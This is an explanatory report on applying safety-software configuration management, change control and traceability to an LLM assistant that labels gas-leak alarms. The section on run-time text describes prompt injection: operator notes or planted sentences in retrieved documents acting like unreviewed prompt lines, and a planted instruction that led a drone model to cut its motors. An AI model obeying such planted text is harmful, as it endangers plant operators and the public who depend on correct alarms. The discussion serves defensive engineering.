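Safety projects ordinarily require outside suppliers to follow their configuration management rules. A company that writes part of an engine controller, for example, agrees to follow the customer's configuration management plan or one the customer has accepted. This works because the customer is important to the supplier. A company that serves the same model to millions of people has little reason to freeze a version for one gas plant, which may not even have a contract with it. Mushkani describes how responsibility is divided when public bodies buy such systems, with one company controlling the weights, a second writing the prompt and the connecting software, and the public body receiving the outputs without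 an audit trail. A plant that bought its assistant from a contractor would be in much the same position.

To reduce the problem, the developer can have the software store any version identifier the supplier returns with an answer. The software can also send the same fifty events every morning and compare the labels with the previous day's, which should reveal a large change, although a small one could pass as normal variation. A large customer might persuade the supplier to keep a version running for an agreed number of years. But if the assessor insists on archiving and retrieval in the full DO-178C sense, the developer probably has to use a model with downloadable weights and accept any resulting loss of ability.

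### Text that arrives at run time

Even on the plant's own server, the approved prompt may be a small part of what the model reads. To make the assistant more useful, the developer might attach to each event the relevant page of the shutdown procedure, the list of bypassed detectors and the operators' notes from the last few shifts. The model would receive all this and the five-line prompt as a single sequence of tokens. Suppliers train models to give priority to the developer's instructions, but training only makes it likely that they will. Chen and colleagues point out that language models cannot enforce rigid boundaries as ordinary software does with permissions and memory protection.

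Now an operator types, "Detector 3 reads high after rain. Ignore until Friday." The note would help a colleague, but it may affect the model much like a sixth line of the prompt. Unlike the rest of the prompt, it has no version number and nobody has reviewed it. If it is still in the file on Monday, it could make the model more likely to choose LOG for a real reading from detector 3. An attacker could also deliberately plant a similar sentence in a document that the software retrieves, which researchers call prompt injection. A planted instruction led one of the drone models to cut the motors.

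Future sensor readings cannot be put in a baseline either. Under safety standards, engineers have always handled this by specifying the type and range of each input, then testing the software with values inside and outside the range. A reading of 24% can affect which branch of a trip's code the processor takes, but it cannot rewrite the comparison, whereas the operator's note effectively does so by removing a detector from the rule in line 3. The note is an input that behaves like a change to the configuration, and DO-178C's rules for configuration items seem to be based on the assumption that nothing is both.

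The developer can at least baseline the sources. The shutdown procedure has a revision number, and the retrieval program, its index and the number of passages it selects can all go into the table. Baselining these items fixes what the model could be shown from the plant's documents, but the notes still change every shift.

Replacing the notes with a form would help more. An operator would choose a detector number and a status from a list, then enter an expiry time. Ordinary code could check these fields, drop the entry when it expires and pass the model a fixed phrase. The information would then have declared types and ranges, like the inputs to a trip. However, operators could no longer tell the assistant anything that the form's designer had not anticipated.

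The plant can log whatever free text remains. Mushkani proposes logging the prompt version, the model identifier, the input and the output together, so that anyone can trace an answer to the text that produced it. If each request contains 20 kilobytes of text and the plant sends a thousand a day, a year's log takes up only about 7 gigabytes. The engineer could see exactly what the model read on the day of the leak. But unlike a baseline, a log doesn't let anyone approve the text before the model acts on it.

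### Why the same configuration can give different answers

Suppose the plant has frozen every row of the table and logged the complete input. The engineer can still rerun the event and get INVESTIGATE instead of LOG, even at a temperature of 0.

Sampling is the easiest cause to remove. A temperature of 0 eliminates it. At higher temperatures, the serving software can repeat the same random-looking choices by storing and reusing the seed, the number from which a program generates them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the randomness of sampling. The scores themselves can still differ slightly between runs.

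The differences come from rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round 100.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors use floating-point numbers, which have more digits but are still rounded, so the order of addition can affect the result. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers for every token.

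In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 12 hardware set-ups, always taking the highest-scoring token. The set-ups differed in the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and in how many requests the server handled together. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of one small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. For two models that answer more directly, the figure was just under 2 points. These results are for BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on these problems disappeared for all four models.

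The record therefore has to include the row for the processor. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), updates to drivers and software libraries can also change the numerical results. A plant with its own server can freeze all of these. The number of requests the server handles together is harder to control, because it depends on how busy the server is.

This number is the batch size. A GPU works more efficiently on many requests at once, so the serving software groups whatever has arrived. The GPU's programs then divide up their additions in the way that is fastest for that batch size, which changes the order of the additions and sometimes the rounding. Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order to the timing of parallel operations on the GPU. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, quotes that explanation and rejects it as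 incomplete. The lab found that a model's calculations are identical every time if the server receives exactly the same set of requests. A single customer still sees the output vary, because that customer doesn't control other people's requests.

The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the GPU programs with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same.

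### What repeatable output costs

The batch-invariant programs are slower. In the lab's speed test with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers in its normal mode and 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, 34%, for SGLang, a widely used serving program. In 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one test prompt, while the batch-invariant mode always produced one. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

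One customer's request for repeatable output can slow down everyone else on a busy server. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of 931 tokens per second for 11 requests run together. When one of the 11 required repeatable output, the whole batch had to use slower programs, and the speed fell to 415. The paper's alternative is to produce tokens the fast way, then recalculate them in fixed-size blocks and discard everything after the first mismatch. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and customers who don't ask for repeatability avoid most of the slowdown.

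*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pads each batch with dummy entries so that its size never changes. In one comparison, a server took 19.4 milliseconds to add a token to each of 32 answers in normal mode, 88.4 with batch-invariant programs and 32.6 with the dummy entries. The guarantee holds only if the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work between GPUs all stay the same. These items make up most of the left-hand column of the table.

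These slowdowns matter to a company that serves thousands of customers but should hardly matter to the gas plant. A label and a 25-word explanation come to about 40 tokens, so even at 88.4 milliseconds per token the operator would have the full answer in under four seconds. A plant with its own server can more simply handle one event at a time. The batch size is then always one, and the ordinary GPU programs should give the same result every time.

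That option could cause delays during a serious leak, which can set off many detectors within seconds. If each answer takes two seconds, the thirtieth event waits a minute. If an engineer allows batches to avoid the queue, the assistant would handle them only during emergencies, and the tests may never have covered that condition. It would be safer to let the most urgent events go first, or to test with the largest batch the plant could produce.

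With a hosted model, the plant depends on the supplier to offer a repeatable mode. Gond and colleagues suggest that cost is why such modes are largely confined to debugging and verification. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on hosted models in which scores from supposedly identical runs on the same task differed by up to 70%.

### Repeatable is not the same as predictable

Rounding can change the label only when two labels have almost the same score. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which a model gave one word 46.65% and another 46.64%. On a different set-up, the second word led by about six percentage points. In the gas plant, rounding should not change the label for a zone with two detectors well above the threshold if SHUTDOWN scores much higher than the other labels. The label is more likely to change for the zone with one high reading, one low reading and a bypassed detector,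 because the prompt doesn't specify which label applies. An unstable label can therefore be a sign of a gap in the requirement.

The position of the label in the answer also matters. Gond and colleagues found that two runs of the same request often agreed for hundreds of tokens but diverged soon after a single token differed. If the assistant writes the label first, the runs have little earlier text in which to diverge. If it reasons at length before choosing, the label may be more accurate but harder to reproduce.

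None of the methods for making output repeatable makes it predictable. An assistant is repeatable if it always gives the same label to the same event, and predictable if engineers can work out in advance how it will label an event they have not tried. The hard-wired trip is both, but a language model with a completely frozen configuration is only repeatable. It could answer SHUTDOWN every time two detectors read 26% and INVESTIGATE every time they read 27%.

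A system can also be somewhat predictable without being repeatable. Nobody can repeat a throw of a die on purpose, but anyone can predict that about a sixth of many throws will be sixes. Similarly, an assistant that samples its labels could have a stable error rate, as long as the events in the tests resemble those in the plant.

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues against deterministic inference altogether, on the grounds that variation is central to how these models work. This argument is not very persuasive for an operator facing a possible leak, since two identical events should get the same advice, but it is stronger for testing. At temperature 0, a label that won by 51% to 49% looks the same as one that won by 99% to 1%, so a developer who runs each test once cannot tell which labels were close. Yuan and colleagues recommend running each test several times with sampling turned on and reporting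 the average with error bars. The plant could test this way, or record each label's score, and still run the assistant at temperature 0.

The engineer needs repeatability to investigate the leak. If the restored assistant answers LOG again, the record is probably complete, and the engineer can change one thing at a time to find the cause. The rerun doesn't show how many other leaks would get the same label, so the engineer has to test other events to find out.

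## Change control: judging the effect of an edited prompt or an updated model

Suppose the restored assistant answers LOG again. The engineer reruns the event several times, leaving out a different line of the prompt each time, and finds that the label changes to SHUTDOWN when line 5 is missing. Line 5, which limits explanations to 25 words, was added last. A developer typed it in after operators complained that they could not read long explanations while alarms were sounding. Under any of the three standards, that edit could have taken days, because someone would first have had to work out what else it might affect.

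### The steps of a controlled change

The standards use different terms, but a change to certified software goes through much the same steps under each of them:

1. Someone files a problem report, which describes the fault and the version that has it. ("Explanations run to 80 words and operators stop reading.")
2. An engineer lists the requirements, code, data, tests and documents that the proposed change could affect, and any hazard it bears on.
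3. A person or board with the necessary authority approves or rejects the change.
4. A developer takes the item from the controlled library, edits it and gives it a new version number.
5. Engineers review the edit and repeat the tests that step 2 identified.
6. The company releases a new baseline, updates its status records and closes the report.

Step 2, the change impact analysis, determines how much work step 5 involves. Repeating every test after every edit would be safest, but verifying a large avionics program can take months, so the standards let developers retest only what a change could have affected, if they can justify the selection. Under IEC 61508, retesting can cover the changed module, the modules it affects, or the complete system, and the standard calls for more at higher safety integrity levels.

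### Why the effect of a code change has limits

This saving depends on the assumption that a change has a bounded effect and that analysis can find the boundary. The assumption is reasonable for code, largely because engineers design the software to make it true.

In a trip built in software instead of wiring, one module might read three gas detectors. A second compares each reading with a threshold of 20% and passes the number of high readings to a third, which closes a valve if that number is two or more. An engineer wants to raise the threshold to 25%. Data-flow analysis lists every place where the program writes or reads a value, so the engineer can trace the threshold through the comparison and the count to the valve. A module that dims the display at night reads none of these values, so it does not need retesting because of this change.

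The interface between the second and third modules limits the effect further because it carries only a whole number from 0 to 3. However badly the comparison goes wrong, the third module can receive only one of these four values, and if engineers have already tested it with all four, those results still hold.

Code can also affect other code in ways that data-flow analysis does not reveal. A slower calculation can make another task miss its deadline, and a stray write can corrupt memory that belongs to a different module. Engineers deal with this by measuring timing and by partitioning, which means that the hardware and operating system keep each program to its own memory and processor time. For software at Levels A to C, DO-178C also requires evidence that the tests exercised the data and control connections between components.

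The same analysis is useless for line 5. Nothing inside the prompt works like the whole number from 0 to 3, and every line enters the calculation of every label. The analysis therefore connects line 5 to every label but doesn't show whether its influence is negligible or enough to turn SHUTDOWN into LOG.

A developer can build such an interface outside the prompt. The software could first send lines 1 to 4 and ask only for a label, then send a second request for an explanation in under 25 words. Between the two requests, ordinary code would accept one of three labels and reject anything else. Line 5 could then not affect the label. The drawbacks are the extra request and that the explanation might not reflect what led the model to the label. A developer who keeps a single prompt has to find out by experiment what line 5 does.

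### What experiments say about edited prompts

Adding an instruction to a prompt can make a model less likely to follow the ones already there. In an example from *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions, including one to write its output in JSON, a rigid data format. Following that instruction caused the model to silently break four of the others. Across three commercial models, the instruction-following rate fell from about 96% with one instruction to between 20% and 60% with twenty.

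The gas plant's prompt has only five lines, so it should be nearer the top of that range. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that tension between instructions is an important reason why performance drops as developers add more. Line 5 forms only four new pairs with the existing lines, and a reviewer can read through them in a minute. It conflicts with line 4 if the explanation has to cover why a bypassed detector's zero reading means nothing. Reading the pairs will not reveal everything, because research summarised in *Instruction Capacity* (2026) shows that the order of instructions and their place in the list also affect how well models follow them. Putting the length limit above line 3 would therefore be a different change from putting it at the end.

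Rewording a prompt can affect results even when the meaning stays the same, but the most alarming figures are old. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites an earlier result in which formatting alone moved scores by up to 76 percentage points on some tasks. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. Current models are much more capable, so nobody should assume that their scores vary as much. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which analysed 132,000 prompt variations, found that prompts with higher average scores were also more stable under changes of style. A small edit to a prompt that works well is therefore probably less risky than the same edit to a poor one, but this is too uncertain for an assessor to accept as a boundary.

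Experiments with real edits are more relevant to change control. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) examines two prompt changes made by the developers of Mini-SWE-agent, an open-source program for repairing software faults. The study ran the same 500 repair tasks before and after each change, using one model at temperature 0.

The first edit renamed the command for submitting finished work and reworded the conditions for using it. Success fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, a drop of 29 tasks. In a simple comparison of the two totals, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so this evidence is only suggestive. The second edit changed how the model sends commands to the computer. Success rose from 37.8% to 62.4%, but Muse and colleagues had sorted the tasks into 60 groups, and 12 of those got worse. Some of the 12 may be noise, because the groups averaged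 about eight tasks and a single extra failure counted as getting worse. Even so, a gas plant could not accept an edit that improved the labels for routine sensor faults but worsened those for zones with a bypassed detector.

Muse and colleagues also propose a partial substitute for impact analysis. They run a few representative tasks from each group with the edited system, check whether the agent carries them out differently, and rank the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. Testing in this order found the groups that had got worse sooner than testing in random order. The method helps a developer decide what to test first, but unlike data-flow analysis, it does not justify leaving the remaining groups untested.

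### A length limit that passed weeks of testing

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April 2026, describes three faults in Claude Code, a tool in which a language model writes and edits programs. One was caused by an instruction much like line 5. Anthropic was about to release a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Among other measures, developers added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. They tested the change internally for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations they ran. The line shipped with the model on 16 April.

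Users had been complaining for weeks because of the other two faults. On 4 March Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and on 26 March it had released a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. Each fault affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline, which the company's own tests did not reproduce at first. During the investigation, staff deleted lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the length limit had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

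An ordinary impact analysis would probably have missed this, because the line concerns message length and its wording doesn't suggest any effect on whether the code is correct. A second reviewer would have had the same difficulty. Re-verification should have caught it, but Anthropic re-verified with a set of evaluations that left out the one that later showed the drop. When a change has no clear boundary, the standards call for repeating the complete verification, which would have helped only if it had included the broader evaluations.

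Impact analysis could have revealed a different problem with the line, which was meant to deal with a habit of Opus 4.7 but also went to users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Such analysis routinely includes listing the configurations a change will reach, which might have kept the line away from two models already in service. Good records also helped end the incident quickly, since staff could remove an identifiable line, measure the difference and restore the previous text.

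These controls can miss faults in code as well as in prompts. The bug that discarded reasoning was in ordinary code, yet it passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

The company has since tightened its process. It runs a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, continues to test the effect of deleting individual lines, and has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It now instructs developers to limit a model-specific change to the model it is meant for. Changes that could make the model less capable also go through a waiting period, a wider set of tests and a gradual release. Most of these controls would be familiar to an avionics engineer, except gradual release, which would be of little use to a plant with one control room.

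### An edit that bypassed review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to direct it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, the change was unauthorised and circumvented the company's review process for prompts. The edit also affected answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that users who asked about a baseball player's salary or the changing name of HBO's streaming service received remarks about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa.

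Almost any test would have revealed the problem, as would a reviewer who read the new sentence, but no one tested or reviewed the change. Impact analysis, approval and retesting work only on changes that someone submits.

The controls that matter here are two routine ones from configuration management, protection against unauthorised changes and load control. If xAI's server had run only prompts whose checksums were on an approved list, the edit would have had no effect, unless the person who made it could also update the list.

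xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Publication lets outsiders inspect a change, provided that the published text is the text that runs. Monitoring limits the damage but does not prevent it, which may be acceptable for a chatbot with millions of conversations a day. A gas plant might have one serious leak in the whole period before anyone notices. Engadget also reports that in February 2025 an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee's unapproved prompt edit for an earlier episode, so the company had already had a warning.

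Some products make this kind of control harder. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex fetches its current prompts from a server. The prompt can change while the installed program stays the same, so checking the program's version would miss the edit. Load control for such a product has to cover whatever the server sends.

### The same prompt with a new model

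The model can also change while the prompt stays the same. This may happen by accident if the plant uses a model alias. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) lists using an alias as a defect in a program's design and recommends updating versions only through change control. The plant will also change models on purpose, when the supplier retires the old version or the plant wants a better one. Aviation engineers treat a new processor or compiler as a change that needs its own analysis, and there are separate rules for requalifying tools. The impact analysis for a new language model has to start from the assumption that any output could be different.

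The wording that suits one model can fail badly on another. In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) asked models whether a design element fulfilled a given requirement in an aerospace project. They developed a prompt by trial and error on GPT-4o mini. Adding the word "directly" (does the design *directly* fulfil the requirement?) raised the share of reported links that were real from 38% to 49%, and the model found as many real links as before.

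They then gave the finished prompt to seven other models and compared it with prompts tuned for each one. Three models did significantly better with their own prompts, although the gains were modest. The other four showed no significant difference in their best scores. But without worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.07 with the reused prompt and 0.40 with its own, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives extra weight to finding all the links. With the reused prompt, it answered "No" to nearly every pair. Alturayeif and colleagues suspect that the word "directly" caused this, although the same word had helped GPT-4o mini. The two prompts also differed in a sentence about the aerospace setting, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. When the prompts included two worked examples, Llama scored 0.45 with either one.

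Those models came from different suppliers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studied successive versions from the same supplier. The models graded how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the study compared their grades with human ones. It used two fixed prompts, one that asks for a grade directly and one that works through a list of questions.

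| Change of model | Exact agreement with people, direct prompt, 2019 test set | Judgments that went from right to wrong, both test sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | 46.8% to 54.1% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 | 45.0% to 46.7% | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues describe the last column as a share of the judgments that the older model got right, but their accuracy figures fit only if it is a share of all judgments. That makes the first row worse, because GPT-5 Mini would then have got wrong nearly half of the judgments that its predecessor got right.

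The second row is more instructive for change control because the new model was better overall, and anyone comparing totals would have approved it, yet about one judgment in eighteen had gone from right to wrong. The result also depends on the prompt. The change to GPT-5 Mini made results much worse in the first row, but with the list of questions it raised agreement on the same test set from 39.0% to 45.1%. A supplier's announcement that a new version is more capable, or another customer's good experience with it, is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave with the plant's five lines.

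For Gemini Flash with the list of questions, 18.3% of the new errors came from answers whose reasoning was sound but whose grade contradicted it. Another language model classified the errors, and the researchers checked 50 of them by hand. This kind of failure would be especially awkward in a control room. In the gas plant, an answer would clearly describe two high readings but label them LOG.

Engineers could do much less testing if they could predict which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to do this for models with downloadable weights. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question about the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale and the newer Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. They tested signals such as the model's confidence and the distance between the old and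 new versions' probabilities. Several signals helped on some kinds of task, but none was best for every task or every update, and combining them rarely improved on the best single one. Some worked well enough for Sheng and Lu to demonstrate a fallback that sends risky cases to the old model. A plant that rents its model can't use this fallback once the supplier has retired the old version, and may not have access to the signals either.

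Developers of coding agents already adapt their prompts to the model. *Harness Engineering* describes one agent with nine base prompts for different model families and another that sends certain instructions to some families but never to Claude. Comments in the second agent's code describe the failures that led to this rule. A change of model therefore usually leads to a change of prompt. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes the procedure used by Tursio, a software company. Tursio runs a set of tests on the new model, revises the prompts for the tasks that fail, and repeats this until all the tests pass. It then runs the regression tests for the whole workload. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and the procedure cut this to a couple of weeks. Sixty days' notice from a supplier would leave no margin for a migration as long as the first, even before an assessor became involved.

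### What developers record about their edits

Impact analysis also depends on knowing why each line of a prompt is there. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in open-source projects up to August 2024 and found that 21.9% were documented. Of the 204 commits (recorded sets of edits) that mentioned the prompt, 142 had a general message like "Update prompts". In one project, a developer changed an instruction to write code in chunks of 150 lines instead of 400, but left a later sentence that asked for the next 400. The study confirmed 15 contradictions of this sort. It found usable tests for comparing behaviour before and after an edit in 7 of 101 projects.

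The same mistake could easily happen at the gas plant. An engineer who changes "20%" to "25%" in line 3 might forget that the software also sends the model a page of the shutdown procedure, which still contains "20%". Searching every controlled item for the old value is ordinary impact analysis, and it works as well for a prompt as for code.

More recent studies cover the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that half of 155 such files had never changed, while *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that between 59% and 67% of its files had changed in more than one commit. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found a single recorded modification for 40.4% of the files whose history it analysed. The samples differ, and an unchanged file may be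 correct or forgotten, so these numbers are weak evidence of quality.

Comparing files within the same project is more useful. Many projects keep separate files for different agents, and when Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections, 16.1% gave different guidance. Dawarich, an application that records where its user has been, tells one agent to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier and another to use a rival program, Biome. Some differences may be deliberate, but nobody can tell which ones without a record.

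Developers want this information. The questions that *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) collected include why someone made a change and whether it unexpectedly made the behaviour worse. Developers could answer both from a problem report and a test record. Mushkani proposes that public bodies merge prompt edits only with a recorded reason and a date. For line 5, that would mean recording the operators' complaint, the four lines the change might disturb and the test results, which would take perhaps half a page.

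### How many test runs line 5 needs

Analysis can't bound the effect of line 5, so the decision depends on tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen suite of important cases and past failures, rerun whenever the model, the prompt or the main documents change. The new outputs don't have to match the old ones word for word, but they must satisfy every constraint the old ones did. Such a suite would permanently include the LOG label that started this investigation.

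The size of the suite determines how small an effect it can reveal. Suppose the four-line prompt labels 95% of events correctly, and line 5 would reduce this to 92%. The developer wants a false alarm no more than 5% of the time if line 5 makes no difference (the significance level), and an 80% chance of noticing if the fall is real (the power). The number of events for each version is approximately

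*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for a two-sided test with these settings. For 95% and 92%, the square bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0736 = 0.1211 and the denominator is 0.0009, so *n* is about 1,060. With only 200 events per version, the developer would miss the fall about three times in four.

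A more reliable assistant needs a larger test because its failures are rarer. A fall in the success rate from 99.9% to 99.7% triples the failure rate, which a safety engineer would want to know. To detect it, the developer has to run about 7,800 events through each version. In that many events, the old prompt would produce about 8 failures and the new one about 23.

These figures assume that the events are independent, that they resemble the ones the plant will actually face, and that someone knows the correct label for each. Repeating an event doesn't add independent evidence if the model runs at temperature 0 on a server with repeatable output, because every run gives the same result. The figures also assume that each version is tested on a different set of events. Testing both versions on the same events usually requires fewer of them, because the developer can then look only at the events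 on which the versions disagree. If line 5 changed 4% of labels from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 435 events would be enough to detect the same three-point fall.

Labeling the test events takes much longer than running them. At two seconds per answer, 2,120 runs take about 70 minutes. But if an experienced engineer needs three minutes to decide on each correct label, preparing 1,060 events takes 53 hours, and preparing 7,800 takes nearly ten working weeks. The labels remain valid for later edits until the requirements change, so building the first suite takes much more work than reusing it.

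### Comparison with safety integrity levels

The developer may also want to show that the new version is good enough, regardless of how the old one performed. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 299 runs without a failure is slightly less than 5%. A developer who sees 299 correct answers in a row can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If one answer is wrong, the same claim requires 473 runs in total.

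| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, with no failures | Safety integrity level that begins at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | SIL 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | SIL 4 |

The last column uses the scale for functions that act only on rare demands, which makes the targets look surprisingly easy to reach. In the earlier example, the gas plant needed only a further factor of 5 from the label and the operator together, and 14 correct labels in a row would support a failure rate below 1 in 5 for the label alone.

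Such a result would not justify assigning the assistant a SIL. The target applies to the whole safety function, so the detectors, the operator and the valve use up part of the permitted failure rate. Only events that call for a shutdown count as demands, and a suite made up mostly of routine faults contains few. More fundamentally, the errors of a frozen model are systematic, like defects in code, and the test can't measure how often the real plant will produce combinations of readings and text that nobody thought to include in the suite.

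The count also starts again after every edit or change of model. Results for the four-line prompt do not establish how often the five-line one fails. Rewording a prompt until it passes makes a lucky pass more likely. If 20 versions each have a true failure rate of exactly 1%, and the developer tries each on a fresh set of 299 events, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The usual remedy is to develop the wording on one set of events and keep another for a single final test.

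### Measuring change against an approved baseline

Eide and Holt would replace the repeated question "what could this edit affect?" with a continuous measurement. In *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, the state that an assessor certified becomes a fixed reference, and the operator keeps measuring how far the system has moved from it. The certified baseline *B* is a region that contains every acceptable state. The distance from the current state *S*(*t*) is

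Δ(*t*) = inf<sub>*b* ∈ *B*</sub> ‖*S*(*t*) − *b*‖

or, in words, the distance to the nearest point of the region. It is zero while the system stays inside.

The proposal distinguishes changes in the model, in measured abilities, in performance at work and in the surroundings. If the system itself has drifted too far, it loses some of its permissions or is tested again. If the surroundings have changed, although the system itself has not, the baseline is no longer a valid reference and the system must be recertified. A gas plant that installed a new type of detector would have to recertify its system even if nobody had edited the prompt. By design, confirmed drift reduces the system's permissions automatically, but only a human review can extend them. Any confirmed failure that leads to recertification must also become a test in the new certification.

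Eide and Holt state that they have not validated the scheme on real or simulated data, and leave open how to combine such different measurements into one distance. For prompts, the distance has to measure change in behaviour, which the plant can only estimate from tests of the size calculated above. A count of changed characters wouldn't work, because deleting the "not" in line 4 would count as a tiny change, while translating all five lines into French would count as a complete rewrite even though it might leave most of the labels unchanged.

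Such measurements could still make small changes easier. An assessor might agree in advance that certain edits can go ahead if the results stay within stated limits, as some newer rules for AI allow. The plant could also run the edited prompt alongside the approved one, without showing the operator the new label, and record every event for which the labels differ. At a thousand events a day, it would collect more than 1,060 comparisons by the second morning. Nearly all would be routine, however, and the plant might wait years for the leak that would have exposed line 5.

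## Traceability: linking requirements, prompt sentences and tests

The engineer found the fault in line 5 by deleting lines, but only after the assistant had mislabelled a real leak. Nobody had recorded which tests would show whether a shorter explanation changed the labels. Developers of certified software have to keep such records. Traceability means recording links in both directions between requirements, the code that implements them and the tests that check them.

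### Links in both directions

In the software version of the gas plant's trip, a system requirement requires the plant to shut down before gas reaches a dangerous concentration. Engineers turn this into a high-level requirement that the software close the valve when two or more detectors in one zone read above 20%. Low-level requirements describe the comparison and the count, and source code implements them. DO-178C calls for a link at each of these three steps, and for links from requirements to test cases, from test cases to the procedures for running them, and from procedures to results. The *Software Traceability Matrix Review Checklist* (2023), a form for reviewing such records, has a question for each of the six links.

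Following the links forwards from requirements to code reveals requirements that were never implemented, and following them backwards reveals code that no requirement calls for. *SWE-052*, the traceability page of NASA's software handbook, recommends a matrix that lists each requirement once, so that an empty cell shows a gap such as an untested requirement. NASA calls an item with no parent an orphan. The team has to decide whether the software needs it and, if so, write the missing requirement. For its more critical software, NASA also wants each requirement linked to related hazards and known defects.

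Some requirements have no parent for a good reason. A team might average three successive readings to suppress noise, even though no system requirement mentions averaging. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement. According to the FAA, developers must record why each derived high-level requirement exists and pass the requirement to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. Those engineers might notice that averaging delays the trip by several seconds.

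### Structural coverage

A trace table records what engineers believe the code does. A module linked to the right requirement may also contain a branch that does something else. Engineers look for such branches through structural coverage analysis, in which they run their tests and record which parts of the program ran.

Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, draw the requirements and the software as two overlapping areas. Checking that every requirement has tests will generally expose a required function that the software lacks, but miss a function that no requirement calls for, because nobody wrote a test for it. Structural coverage can reveal that extra function as code the tests never ran. NASA gives four explanations for such code: a requirement is missing, a test is missing, the software doesn't need the code, or developers have deliberately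 deactivated it.

Pothon points out that only tests based on requirements count towards coverage. This is because people who write tests from the code tend to take its actual output as the expected result, according to a passage quoted by Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. Prompt developers can make the same mistake by running some events through the model, glancing at the labels and saving them as the correct answers.

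The weakest measure, statement coverage, requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Stronger measures examine decisions. Take the zone with one high reading, one low reading and a bypassed detector, for which the prompt specifies no label, and suppose the plant's engineers now settle on SHUTDOWN. In code, the rule would be a decision with two conditions:

- A: two or more detectors in the zone read above 20%.
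- B: one detector reads above 20% and another is on bypass.

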